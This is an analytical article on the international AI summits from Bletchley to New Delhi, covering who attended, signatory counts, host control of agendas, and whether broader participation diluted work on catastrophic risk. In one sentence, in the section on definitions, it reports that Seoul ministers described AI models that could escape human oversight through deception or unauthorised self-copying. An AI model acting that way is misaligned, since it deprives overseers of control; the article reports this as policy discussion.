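# Broad participation and the focus on catastrophic risk at international AI summits

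## The AI summits and the dispute over who should take part

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence. The British government hosted the first in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and a fifth should follow in Geneva in June 2027.

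The summits have grown, and their focus has changed. The UK capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, whereas Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gave the summit's purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. By New Delhi, most of the programme concerned access, skills and economic growth.

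Some people who work on AI safety think that broader participation weakened the summits' work on the most serious dangers. Some advocates of inclusion think that a small circle of officials, experts and companies lacks the legitimacy to decide these matters for everyone else, and that small meetings protect the companies already in the lead.

### What the terms mean and what a summit can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and those expected to match or exceed them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, ties the term to the most advanced models of the day and gives no technical threshold, so a system at the frontier in 2023 may be ordinary now. The declaration also includes narrower systems with harmful capabilities.

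Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example from mass-casualty weapons, severe cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. The governments at Bletchley wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul six months later, ministers wrote instead of "severe risks" and gave more detail, describing models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission.

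The declarations that governments sign at the summits are not legally binding, and no treaty set up the series. The New Delhi declaration describes each of its seven initiatives as "voluntary". Companies' promises are also voluntary, and no law or treaty enforces them. At Seoul, leading AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they undertook to define intolerable levels of risk and to hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, gives the number of signatories as 20, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

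Summits attract publicity, so a government that refuses to sign a text with no legal force still has to explain why. When the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign in Paris, their refusal dominated the news, and the British prime minister's spokesperson had to defend the decision in terms of the national interest, as Reuters reported.

A summit can also set deadlines. The full Seoul texts, in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contain two that fell due before the Paris summit. Ministers looked forward to the final version of a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and they stated an ambition to develop proposals on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Scientists led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published the report about a week before the Paris summit. The Paris text does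 not mention thresholds.

### The four summits and their signatories

| Date | Official name | Host | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders): 10 countries and the EU. Seoul Ministerial Statement: 27 countries and the EU |
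| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | France, with India as co-chair | Paris Statement: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | India | New Delhi Declaration: 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February; 91 signatories in all by 24 February |

Published counts of signatories differ. For Seoul, some accounts give 11 and others 27 or 28, because leaders and ministers signed separate texts on successive days. China signed at Bletchley, in Paris and in New Delhi, but signed neither Seoul text.

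Counts of the Paris signatories are usually 58 or 61. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 60 names, of which 58 are countries, and the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists the same 60. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also reported 58 countries. The 61 "countries and regional blocs" in Caroli's analysis match neither official copy. Untidy early versions of the list may explain some of the confusion. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and reaches 73 entries by including bodies such as the consumer federation BEUC and the AI company Hugging Face.

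The number of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration rose as more governments signed. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave a total of 88 countries and international organisations, which Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) broke down into 86 countries and two organisations. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to the Indian government announcement in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

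Official Indian copies of the declaration date from different stages of this process. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two latecomers. A longer list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has Saudi Arabia at number 70, three places lower than in the embassy's copy, which suggests a total of about 92. One table in the overview on Sunil Abraham's website gives "88 countries + EU + IFAD", which counts the two organisations twice.

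According to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, so more than two dozen attended without signing. The United States was not among the 58 countries that signed in Paris, but it joined the much longer list of signatories in New Delhi. A high number of signatories may reflect wide agreement or a text that commits them to very little.

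### Three meanings of "broad"

A summit can be broad in the number of states that take part, the range of non-state participants, or the range of topics it covers. Non-state participants can include companies, academics, trade unions and civil society (organised groups that are neither government nor business, such as rights groups, charities and campaign groups). A host can widen a summit in one of these respects and leave it narrow in another, but people on both sides of the dispute call a summit broad or narrow without distinguishing between them.

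A fairly wide range of states signed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia alongside the G7 countries, but the British hosts kept the meeting on frontier AI. They also narrowed the list of states for more operational talks. Only ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies, joined the second day's talks on testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

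The summits' agenda first widened at the leaders' session in Seoul, even though far fewer countries signed the declaration there than at Bletchley. The signatories, ten mostly rich countries and the EU, expanded the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity".

The governance working group for the Paris summit included a moderate number of states but a wide range of participants. Abhishek Singh and Henri Verdier chaired it for the Indian and French governments. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes seven months of meetings among 29 states (about as many as had signed at Bletchley), six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations.

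The Paris and New Delhi summits both included more states and covered more topics, and Paris also brought in many more non-state participants. Because these changes happened together, the totals alone cannot show whether any of them contributed to a decline in work on catastrophic risk, if there was one.

### The two positions

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, makes the safety advocates' case in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20 and others were already working on the wider social questions about AI, and that Bletchley added a place to discuss extreme risks from advanced systems. In his view, work on these risks needs technical and security experts and the cooperation of the United States, which is easier to win for a narrow programme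 than for sweeping regulation. He argues that putting AI investment, inclusion, present-day harms and extreme risk on one agenda would set the communities that care about each against one another and produce "watered down outputs" on all of them. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged countries not to sign the Paris text, which it considered vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

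AI will affect people everywhere, but a few companies in a few countries build it. Advocates of inclusion argue that the people affected should have a say in how developers design AI and how governments control it, and should share in the benefits. China Daily reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called at Seoul for "inclusive global governance tools". The French organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that people across the world had told them they did not want to be passive consumers of AI. The Indian government presented the New Delhi summit as a chance to put the priorities of emerging economies at the centre, and Fortune found that many participants hoped the benefits would spread beyond a few American and Chinese companies. The overview on Sunil Abraham's website goes further, claiming that a safety-first approach can entrench existing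 inequalities of power. It attributes this claim to the governments at Seoul, but their published texts contain no such sentence.

Many people hold parts of both positions. Ó hÉigeartaigh wants agreements among all the countries that lead in AI, including China, and sees a bridging role for states such as Singapore. He objects to mixing topics but does not argue for keeping poorer countries out. Guterres coupled his call for inclusion with a safety complaint, that companies and governments deploy AI with little oversight. The governments at Bletchley resolved to bring more countries into their work on frontier risk. By Caroli's account, many of the civil society groups that were disappointed by the Paris summit had been enthusiastic about Bletchley because the dangers were taken seriously there.

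### Dilution and how to check for it

The safety advocates' complaint needs to be testable. Dilution here means a fall in the agenda time, declaration text or follow-up that a summit gives to catastrophic risk. All three can be checked, but each can mislead.

Agenda time here means the share of the official programme that deals with catastrophic risk and the rank of the people in the room. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that in Paris, outside organisations used hotels around the city to present work on security threats, while the organisers sent discussion of the new scientific report to a back room. Caroli counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some of which dealt with loss of human control. Catastrophic risk was thus discussed often at events across the city but almost never on the main stage. The main stage is the better measure of the attention a summit gives the subject, because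 heads of government are there. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups had the theme of safe and trusted AI, which covers far more than catastrophic risk.

Word counts show a steep drop in safety language across the summits' outcome documents. The overview on Sunil Abraham's website lists 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul, six for Paris and none for New Delhi. These figures cover sets of documents, so 82 is far too high for the Bletchley Declaration alone. The overview also lists no uses of "open" for New Delhi, although the declaration refers to open-source applications. Its zeros for "safety" and "risk" are correct for the New Delhi text.

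Relying on single words can also understate the attention governments gave to catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" occurs once in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the Seoul texts, yet ministers spelled out the dangers of weapons and lost control at Seoul. A safer test is whether governments named a catastrophic danger and undertook to act on it. At Bletchley and Seoul they did both. In the Paris Statement they praised those two summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to the integrity of information. In New Delhi they mentioned the security of AI systems and industry-led voluntary measures but did not mention catastrophe.

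The work that governments, companies and scientists did on catastrophic risk between summits did not decline in step with the attention the risk received at the summits themselves. By the time of the Paris summit, the scientific report was out. According to Caroli, many of the companies that had made safety commitments at Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety plans in Paris. They showed new products instead. Judging the focus on catastrophic risk therefore requires looking at both the declarations and the follow-up, because the companies had done safety work but little of it reached the leaders at the summit.

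## How a host decides who attends and what is discussed

The summit series has no members and no permanent secretariat. No rule settles who may take part, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous meeting. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, call the arrangement ad hoc and see a gap in continuity whenever one host hands over to the next. The four work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and rights groups, and for the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi.

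The host government chooses the summit's name, themes and guests, and leads the talks on the declaration. Any secretariat is temporary. France set one up just for the Paris summit, and a French team worked on the event for almost a year, according to the organisers' press kit.

### From the host's offer to the declaration

Governments that want to host make an offer, as France did on its president's initiative. How governments choose between offers is not public. Switzerland's turn in 2027 became certain only during the New Delhi summit, sixteen months before it was due to host. The United Arab Emirates announced that it would co-host the Swiss summit and host the next one in 2028, but nobody had confirmed this when Hickok and colleagues wrote. They argue that this uncertainty makes it hard for civil society groups to raise money and plan their work, so these groups react to each host in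 turn.

Co-chairs provide some continuity between summits, as the UK did in Seoul. India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting its own, and had seats on the French steering committee and in all five working groups.

The host also names the event. Three hosts chose "Safety", "Action" and "Impact" respectively for their titles. *From Delhi to Geneva*, a February 2026 brief by the Global Network Initiative and CCG, treats the three words as stages in a changing story about AI. The name probably influences what officials and companies decide to announce.

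The British government set the themes of the Bletchley summit before it consulted widely. It published five objectives and then, because places were limited, invited views from people who would not attend. The government's summary of the consultation counts 24 events, some with partners such as the Royal Society and the trade association techUK. The British Academy ran one of four official pre-summit events, a private roundtable on 12 October 2023, and its *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* page describes the results as meant to feed directly into the planning. People at the events raised deepfakes, fraud, biased systems, job losses and monopoly power. The government's summary is dated 31 October, the day before the summit opened, and officials noted in it that the views were not government policy.

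Developers had earlier and closer access than civil society groups. Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, began discussions with other countries and leading developers in early September, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction. Civil society groups had a roundtable with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan.

In Paris, the French government appointed five envoys, one for each theme, to run the working groups. In New Delhi, the Indian government organised the summit around three principles, which it called sutras, and seven themes, which it called chakras. Non-state groups could contribute within these themes, but before a host sets its themes they can only offer advice. For example, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, promised in *Building momentum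 from Delhi to Geneva* (2026) to hold regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts, who do not have to follow them.

Only governments negotiate and sign the declaration, and leaders' personal representatives usually do most of the negotiating before the summit. A campaign group can lobby its own government, or speak in a preparatory group if the host has created one. The host may also write the record of the discussions. After Bletchley, the UK government published a chair's summary, and British officials chose which points to highlight.

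Hosts arrange company pledges separately from the declaration. The pledges need the companies' signatures, so a company that dislikes a clause can hold out for a change. Trade unions and rights groups can't do the same with the declaration, because a host can publish it without their consent. For the New Delhi summit, the Indian government drew up a new set of pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. Thirteen leading developers endorsed them, according to a commentary by Varsha Radhakrishnan for CPPR, an Indian think tank.

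The Indian organisers also offered texts that willing governments could sign without the whole summit's agreement. By Radhakrishnan's account, 22 countries signed a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, and 24 endorsed voluntary principles on teaching people new skills. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, joined 20 countries in an alliance on inclusion, and the International Labour Organization worked on a guide to fair transitions for workers. UN agencies could therefore put their names to the New Delhi summit's results, which most civil society groups could not do.

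A host has no obligation to continue the previous summit's work, so France could leave Seoul's risk thresholds out of the Paris text. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, points out that the New Delhi summit created no means of enforcement. One project, the Trusted AI Commons, does have a follow-up body. India hosts a small secretariat for this shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, and an informal steering group is supposed to meet twice a year.

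### Who could get in

| Summit | Rule of admission | States and international bodies | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Invitation only, about 100 places | 28 governments including the host, 7 international bodies | 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and related bodies |
| Seoul, 2024 | Invitation only, partly online | 20 governments including both hosts, 3 international bodies | 9 academic and civil society bodies, 18 companies and related bodies |
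| Paris, 2025 | Invitation, with a separate leaders' session on the second day | More than 100 countries | Almost 1,000 people on the first day |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Open registration, except on the leaders' day | More than 100 countries, 20 international organisations | 500,000 to 600,000 visitors |

The figures for Bletchley and Seoul count organisations on the published lists, while the others count countries and people, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

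The British government wanted people at Bletchley "who have already done thinking in this area", according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a rule that favours established experts. Clifford planned for about 100 guests, divided roughly equally between ministers, heads of frontier companies, academics and civil society. He said he limited the number because the venue was small and he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He admitted that this meant "very tough choices about invitations", in a post quoted by the Scottish technology news site DIGIT.

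The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 120 entries besides the UK itself, so the limit of 100 was at best approximate, unless some guests represented more than one body. The largest group, academia and civil society, has 46 names. At least 17 of them are universities or their departments, and none is a trade union. The group also includes Cohere for AI, a research lab belonging to the developer Cohere, and rights groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute. Other groups protested about the guest list in an open letter in October 2023.

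The list was also uneven by region. Half of the 40 industry and related bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Only six of the 27 EU member governments took part.

Six months later, the hosts of the Seoul summit promised in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024) to bring together governments and "select" leaders from industry, academia and civil society. Academic and civil society bodies fell from 46 at Bletchley to nine in Seoul, and companies and related bodies fell from 40 to 18, according to the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies and related bodies therefore outnumbered academic and civil society bodies two to one in Seoul.

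The summits have no membership rule, so attending one gives nobody a claim to a place at the next, though the large developers attended both Bletchley and Seoul. Only six of the 46 academic and civil society bodies listed at Bletchley appear under that heading on the Seoul list, among them the Future of Life Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Of the 18 companies and related bodies at Seoul, 15 had been at Bletchley, where the British government listed one of them, the Technology Innovation Institute, under academia and civil society. The Seoul list may be incomplete, since it names only 20 governments, while 27 countries signed the ministerial statement.

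The Paris summit was larger, and its organisers spread participation over many months. They created a steering committee of about 40 countries and international institutions, with members from academia, business and civil society as well. The committee met five times and set the general direction of five working groups, in which more than 700 people took part from summer 2024. The French foreign ministry instead counts about 30 countries and institutions on the committee and more than 800 people in the groups. More than 500 organisations also attended five civil society meetings, and a public consultation drew several thousand contributions.

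Access to the main event was narrower. France invited guests for their "commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". This left the host to judge who qualified and may have favoured groups that already agreed with its aims. Almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society came on 10 February, and world leaders met on the second day, according to AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report*. The French plan included high-level guests from companies and civil society at the leaders' session. Only a few leading figures in AI joined the heads of state for dinner at the Élysée Palace the evening before the leaders' session.

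New Delhi had the most open rule. Visitors only had to register, officials explained in Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India's National e-Governance Division put attendance at about 600,000 people, with more than 900,000 views online. The responsible minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a lower figure of more than 500,000 in News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). His figure was for visitors to the exhibition of AI products that ran alongside the conference, and it is unclear whether someone who came on three days was counted once or three times. Neither figure measures how many people took part in policy discussions.

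The number of sessions and speakers is a better guide to the conference itself. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reports more than 500 sessions and over 3,250 speakers and panellists. The Indian organisers accredited civil society sessions as part of the main programme and recognised outside events before the summit. The Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* describes one of these events, a workshop in Geneva in December 2025.

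The seven working groups were a separate way to take part. More than 100 countries joined them, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an Indian government briefing. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* (2026) describes the members as governments, international organisations and experts. It does not mention civil society, though some people from civil society may have joined as experts.

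### The leaders' day in New Delhi

Hickok and colleagues argue that this openness did not extend to the people who made decisions. They write that the organisers did not let civil society attend when the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives on 19 February 2026. In their account, the government had granted civil society space without negotiating the terms with it.

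The published entry rules were a little less absolute. *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* (Panda, 2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics and IT ministry, restricted the venue that day to invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media. Upstox (2026) reported a notice that also admitted registered delegates with valid badges. Entry therefore depended on a badge, and a few people from civil society may have had one. Hickok and colleagues had gathered more than 400 people at a side event in New Delhi, so they were in a good position to hear who was turned away. As organisers, they also have an interest in better access.

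Krishnan attributed the restriction to the leaders' security needs. Security can explain why the public was kept out, but company heads were admitted along with heads of state. The Indian Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that industry leaders would address the opening ceremony alongside Modi, the French president and the UN Secretary-General. The day before, delegates had to leave the convention area by 4.30 pm because Modi was giving a dinner for state guests and business leaders, according to NewsDrum's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Radhakrishnan adds that heads of state and technology executives had a leaders' plenary and a CEO roundtable, while unions, human rights defenders and other civil society groups had no comparable platform.

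Hickok and colleagues describe a wider "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite civil society groups to speak at sessions and on panels but largely exclude them from setting agendas and making decisions.

### Attendance, voice and influence

Separating attendance, voice and influence makes the paradox easier to follow. Attendance means being at the summit. Voice means having a chance to present a view there, for example in a speech, a written submission or a working group. Influence means that a participant's words or actions change the agenda, the text or a decision. Attendance is easy to count and speaking slots fairly easy, but judging influence requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The GNI and CCG brief therefore focuses on formal routes to influence, such as working groups that take part in drafting, and on published explanations of how officials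 used the advice they received.

The Bletchley summit had few places, but those who attended had a good deal of opportunity to speak. Academics and campaigners shared a small venue with ministers and company heads, and the British hosts described the first day as an open discussion across disciplines. The second day's talks on testing models were for selected governments and companies. Outsiders had little formal influence, because the objectives were set before they were consulted and governments wrote the declaration. People at the pre-summit events did ask for a single assessment of the worldwide evidence on AI risks, and governments later supported the scientific report that Yoshua Bengio led, but British officials may well have wanted such a report already.

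Seoul had the fewest academic and civil society bodies on its published list. techUK reports that it held an event with Donelan for more than 50 senior business representatives a week before the British summit, and the heads of some research institutes spoke on a panel there. The event let them express their views, but there is little sign that anyone outside government and the companies changed what the leaders signed.

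Participants in Paris had the best formal chance of influence, since the French organisers made the working groups responsible for jointly preparing the summit's results. The results included practical projects. More than 200 people worked on public interest AI, and they planned a platform for shared data and open models, among other things. Another group prepared a network to observe how AI changes work. Hickok and colleagues judge that the effect of the Paris groups varied. Just after the summit, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) reported that more than 80 experts had signed its call for a more meaningful role for civil society.

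The Statement that leaders signed in Paris is weaker evidence of influence. The organisations behind the public and expert consultation published the results in *Citizens and Experts Unite*, which lists shared standards for safe AI and scientific cooperation on AI risks among the priorities. The Statement set no such standards. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute over the summits, because the people France consulted asked for work on safety, but the consultation did not secure it. Their participation is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of that work from the text.

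Far more people attended the New Delhi summit than any earlier one, and thousands had a chance to speak. Hickok and colleagues say that few of them could affect the main decisions, but they think wider engagement across the series helped bring sovereignty, equity and inclusion into the discussion. The Indian government wanted to discuss those subjects anyway, so it is difficult to separate the participants' effect from the host's preference.

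If most attendees at a summit cannot change its agenda, their number alone cannot explain why the agenda moved away from catastrophic risk. A large audience could still affect the agenda indirectly, because a host that expects one may plan the programme to suit it.

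## How more participants could weaken work on catastrophic risk

Safety advocates make four arguments against wider summits. First, leaders and officials have limited time, so each added topic leaves less of it for frontier AI. Second, a text that every government must accept may be only as strong as the least willing government will sign. Third, a summit on all of AI repeats the work of the UN, the OECD and the G20, and leaves no forum dedicated to the most capable systems. Fourth, the few states and companies whose consent matters most may lose interest or refuse to sign.

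Scholars of international cooperation developed much of this reasoning for climate and trade talks, long before the first AI summit. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treated international bodies as deliberately designed by states, which choose who may join separately from which issues the body covers and how members control its decisions. Snidal and 29 co-authors later applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that weighed different choices of membership and scope for the summits.

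### Less time for each topic

The people who can change a country's or a company's AI policy have limited time. In *The AI Summit Series*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Velasco lists other events they are already expected to attend every year: the G7 and G20 summits, the World Economic Forum, and AI meetings of the OECD, UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency. They cannot attend them all. Writing before the Paris summit, for which France planned five workstreams, she argued that top representatives could not engage deeply with several workstreams at one event. They would either give each a little attention or neglect some.

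Catastrophic risk loses time on a broader agenda if the host or the leaders rank it below growth or jobs, though they need not do so. The French plan put it at a disadvantage because safety was only one part of the workstream on trust, so it had to compete for time within that workstream as well as with the other four workstreams.

Velasco also points out that a host with few resources will struggle to build on its predecessor's work if the list of topics keeps growing. As declarations on many subjects accumulate across summits, it becomes hard to keep track of what governments have promised. Velasco and colleagues think a larger membership probably makes it harder to run a results-driven event with informal support. They add that the early hosts had expertise in frontier AI safety, which later hosts may lack.

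Advocates of inclusion can reply that a bigger summit also has more time and staff. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI article by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues from the month before the Paris summit, describes a plan with two official days, two science days, a cultural weekend and dozens of side events. Members of the Paris working groups had months to do their work. Experts on biological weapons and experts on employment can meet at the same time in different rooms. This works for specialists and junior officials but not for presidents and company heads, who can attend only one meeting at a time.

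A wide range of topics may also attract people who would otherwise stay away. Dennis and colleagues thought that the French agenda could raise awareness and bring emerging AI powers such as India to the table, but warned that it "risks diluting" the focus on safety. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, who criticize the Paris summit, give a historical example in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). Governments shared technical knowledge about civilian nuclear power at a conference in Geneva in 1955. According to Campos and Touzet, discussing the benefits drew attention to nuclear safety and helped create a lasting international forum during the Cold War. However, the Geneva delegates shared a technical background and discussed a single technology, so the conference was more like Bletchley than like a summit that also covers culture and jobs.

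The argument about time applies much more to adding topics than to adding participants. Civil society groups take up little of a leader's day. Velasco wants to give them a larger part in the summits, with equal representation for each category of stakeholder on planning committees. At Seoul, the agenda widened while attendance fell, and CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* finds "some merit" in the criticism that the new topics diluted what had made Bletchley unique.

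### What the least willing government will sign

Any party can block an agreement that needs everyone's consent. The political scientist Arild Underdal therefore proposed the "law of the least ambitious program", which holds that such an agreement goes no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, considered the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, an example of this law. He recommended limiting key climate agreements to the most important countries and giving them strong incentives not to defect. Velasco and colleagues cite Victor when they warn that a summit with universal membership, like the UN's, could lose its focus and its members could struggle to agree. They list "watered-down outcomes" among the risks of opening the summits to all countries.

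A made-up example, not taken from any of these works, gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Suppose each government has a strictest rule on frontier AI that it would accept, on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 1 (very strict). Suppose also that each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale, independently of the others. If all N governments must agree, the strictest possible rule is the lowest limit in the group. All of them accept a rule of strictness x only if every limit is at least x, which has probability (1 − x)^N. Integrating this probability over x from 0 to 1 gives the expected value of the lowest limit, 1/(N + 1).

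| Who must agree | Number of signatories | Expected strictness of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All of 5 states | 5 | 0.17 |
| All of 28 states | 28 | 0.03 |
| All of 86 states | 86 | 0.01 |
| Only those of the 28 states whose limit is above 0.5 | About 14 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the host drops the unanimity requirement and invites only governments willing to go beyond 0.5 to sign. About half of the 28 qualify. The lowest limit among them is 0.53 on average, one fifteenth of the way from 0.5 to 1. The resulting rule is about fifteen times stricter than the unanimous one, but it does not cover the 14 least willing states.

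The fall from 0.17 to 0.03 comes entirely from the veto. Participants without a vote cannot cause it, so neither the hundreds of thousands of visitors in New Delhi nor the charities and trade unions in the Paris working groups could have weakened the declaration this way. In Koremenos and colleagues' terms, the problem lies in the rules of control as much as in the membership. They note that some international bodies give each state an equal vote, while others weight votes or require a large majority.

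The effect also disappears if states can decline to sign, as they can at the AI summits. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris, and 58 countries signed without them. Hesitant governments can still have an informal veto, because a host usually wants a long list of signatories and may soften the text beforehand to win them over. The pressure to weaken the text therefore depends on how much the host cares about the number of signatories.

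The least realistic part of the example is probably its assumption that governments decide independently. EU members and other allies often take similar positions. If the 28 states formed four blocs, each with a single position, the expected rule would be 0.20 instead of 0.03. Most of the weakening in the example also happens early. Going from 5 states to 28 lowers the expected rule by 0.13, and going from 28 to 86 lowers it by only another 0.02. A newcomer lowers the rule only if it is less willing than every state already present, and for the 29th state the chance of that is 1 in 29. On this logic, the 28 countries at Bletchley were already enough to produce an almost empty text.

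The governments at Bletchley nevertheless named catastrophic harm. Their positions may have been similar, and the declaration did not bind them to anything. In recommendations for that summit (the current version is Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI would have called the result "adequate" only if all the participants had recognised a risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit the building of ever larger models. The Bletchley Declaration did neither. That fits the theory of the least willing signatory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that hardly any government wanted such limits.

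Victor thought that non-binding agreements could help when combined with regular reviews and high-level conferences, as in the cooperation among North Sea countries. Governments will usually accept stricter wording if the consequences of breaking it are milder. The AI summits already have the non-binding texts and the high-level conference but no reviews, so the mild consequences of breaking a commitment are a weakness as well as an advantage.

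Advocates of inclusion have two good replies. First, some problems need joint action by all, as Koremenos and colleagues note. If a developer in a country outside a strict agreement loses control of a dangerous model, the signatories may suffer too. Second, the least willing government may be a founding participant. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls a Times report that the United States had insisted that the Paris statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. If the report is right, the pressure to drop the most serious risks came from a founding participant that leads the world in frontier AI, and leaving out poorer countries would not have removed it.

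### Bargaining in a small room

Having more participants can slow negotiations even when none of them intends to use a veto. *A minilateral solution for global climate change?* (Falkner, 2015) reviews proposals for "minilateral" climate clubs, in which the few states that matter most negotiate among themselves. Supporters of these clubs start from the economist Mancur Olson's claim that larger groups fall further short of providing what all their members need. A small group has fewer interests to reconcile and fewer side deals to make, and its negotiators can more easily trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

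Falkner gives two examples. After 1945, a small club of major economies negotiated a series of trade agreements under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, away from public attention and from industries that wanted protection. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, two weeks of talks among all countries failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on the Copenhagen Accord in an informal meeting. The Accord was only a short political statement, though governments later built it into the UN climate agreements.

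Having fewer parties makes it easier to find a deal they want, but helps little if they do not want one. Falkner himself concludes that clubs are unlikely to remove the deeper obstacles to an ambitious climate agreement. A later assessment, *Climate clubs* (2021), found that clubs set up to negotiate targets can bargain more efficiently but struggle with fairness and with conflicts over who pays. Falkner adds that developing countries fear exclusion from the talks.

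People without a vote could still affect the bargaining, because negotiators may posture for their supporters at home when they know that the press and campaigners are watching. Falkner reports the argument that negotiators build trust more easily behind closed doors. An audience matters less at the AI summits than at a climate conference, because leaders' representatives settle most of the text before the crowds arrive. Observers can also be useful after the negotiations. Dennis and colleagues want companies to report on their safety plans at every summit, because regular public scrutiny would press them to keep their promises.

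### A forum for frontier AI

Velasco argues that the summit series needs a distinct niche. She writes that no other major forum has focused mainly on frontier AI. She would define the series by that focus, its openness to companies and civil society, and close links with AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems. The summit could help these institutes agree on a research agenda, share data and develop common tests.

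Velasco expects an AI summit without a niche to decline. Senior people choose among similar events, and if the summit offers them nothing that the G20 or the OECD does not, they will send someone more junior or stay away. The company commitments made at Seoul show what the series can add, and she doubts that such commitments could have come out of a forum mainly for states, such as the G7 or G20.

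Velasco and colleagues attribute the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope. They fear that a summit on AI in general would replace a core group of frontier developers with a much larger group of technology companies, and get caught up in broader disputes such as how to regulate social media. They also observe that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with the wider questions. Another forum on those questions would give these countries more meetings to staff.

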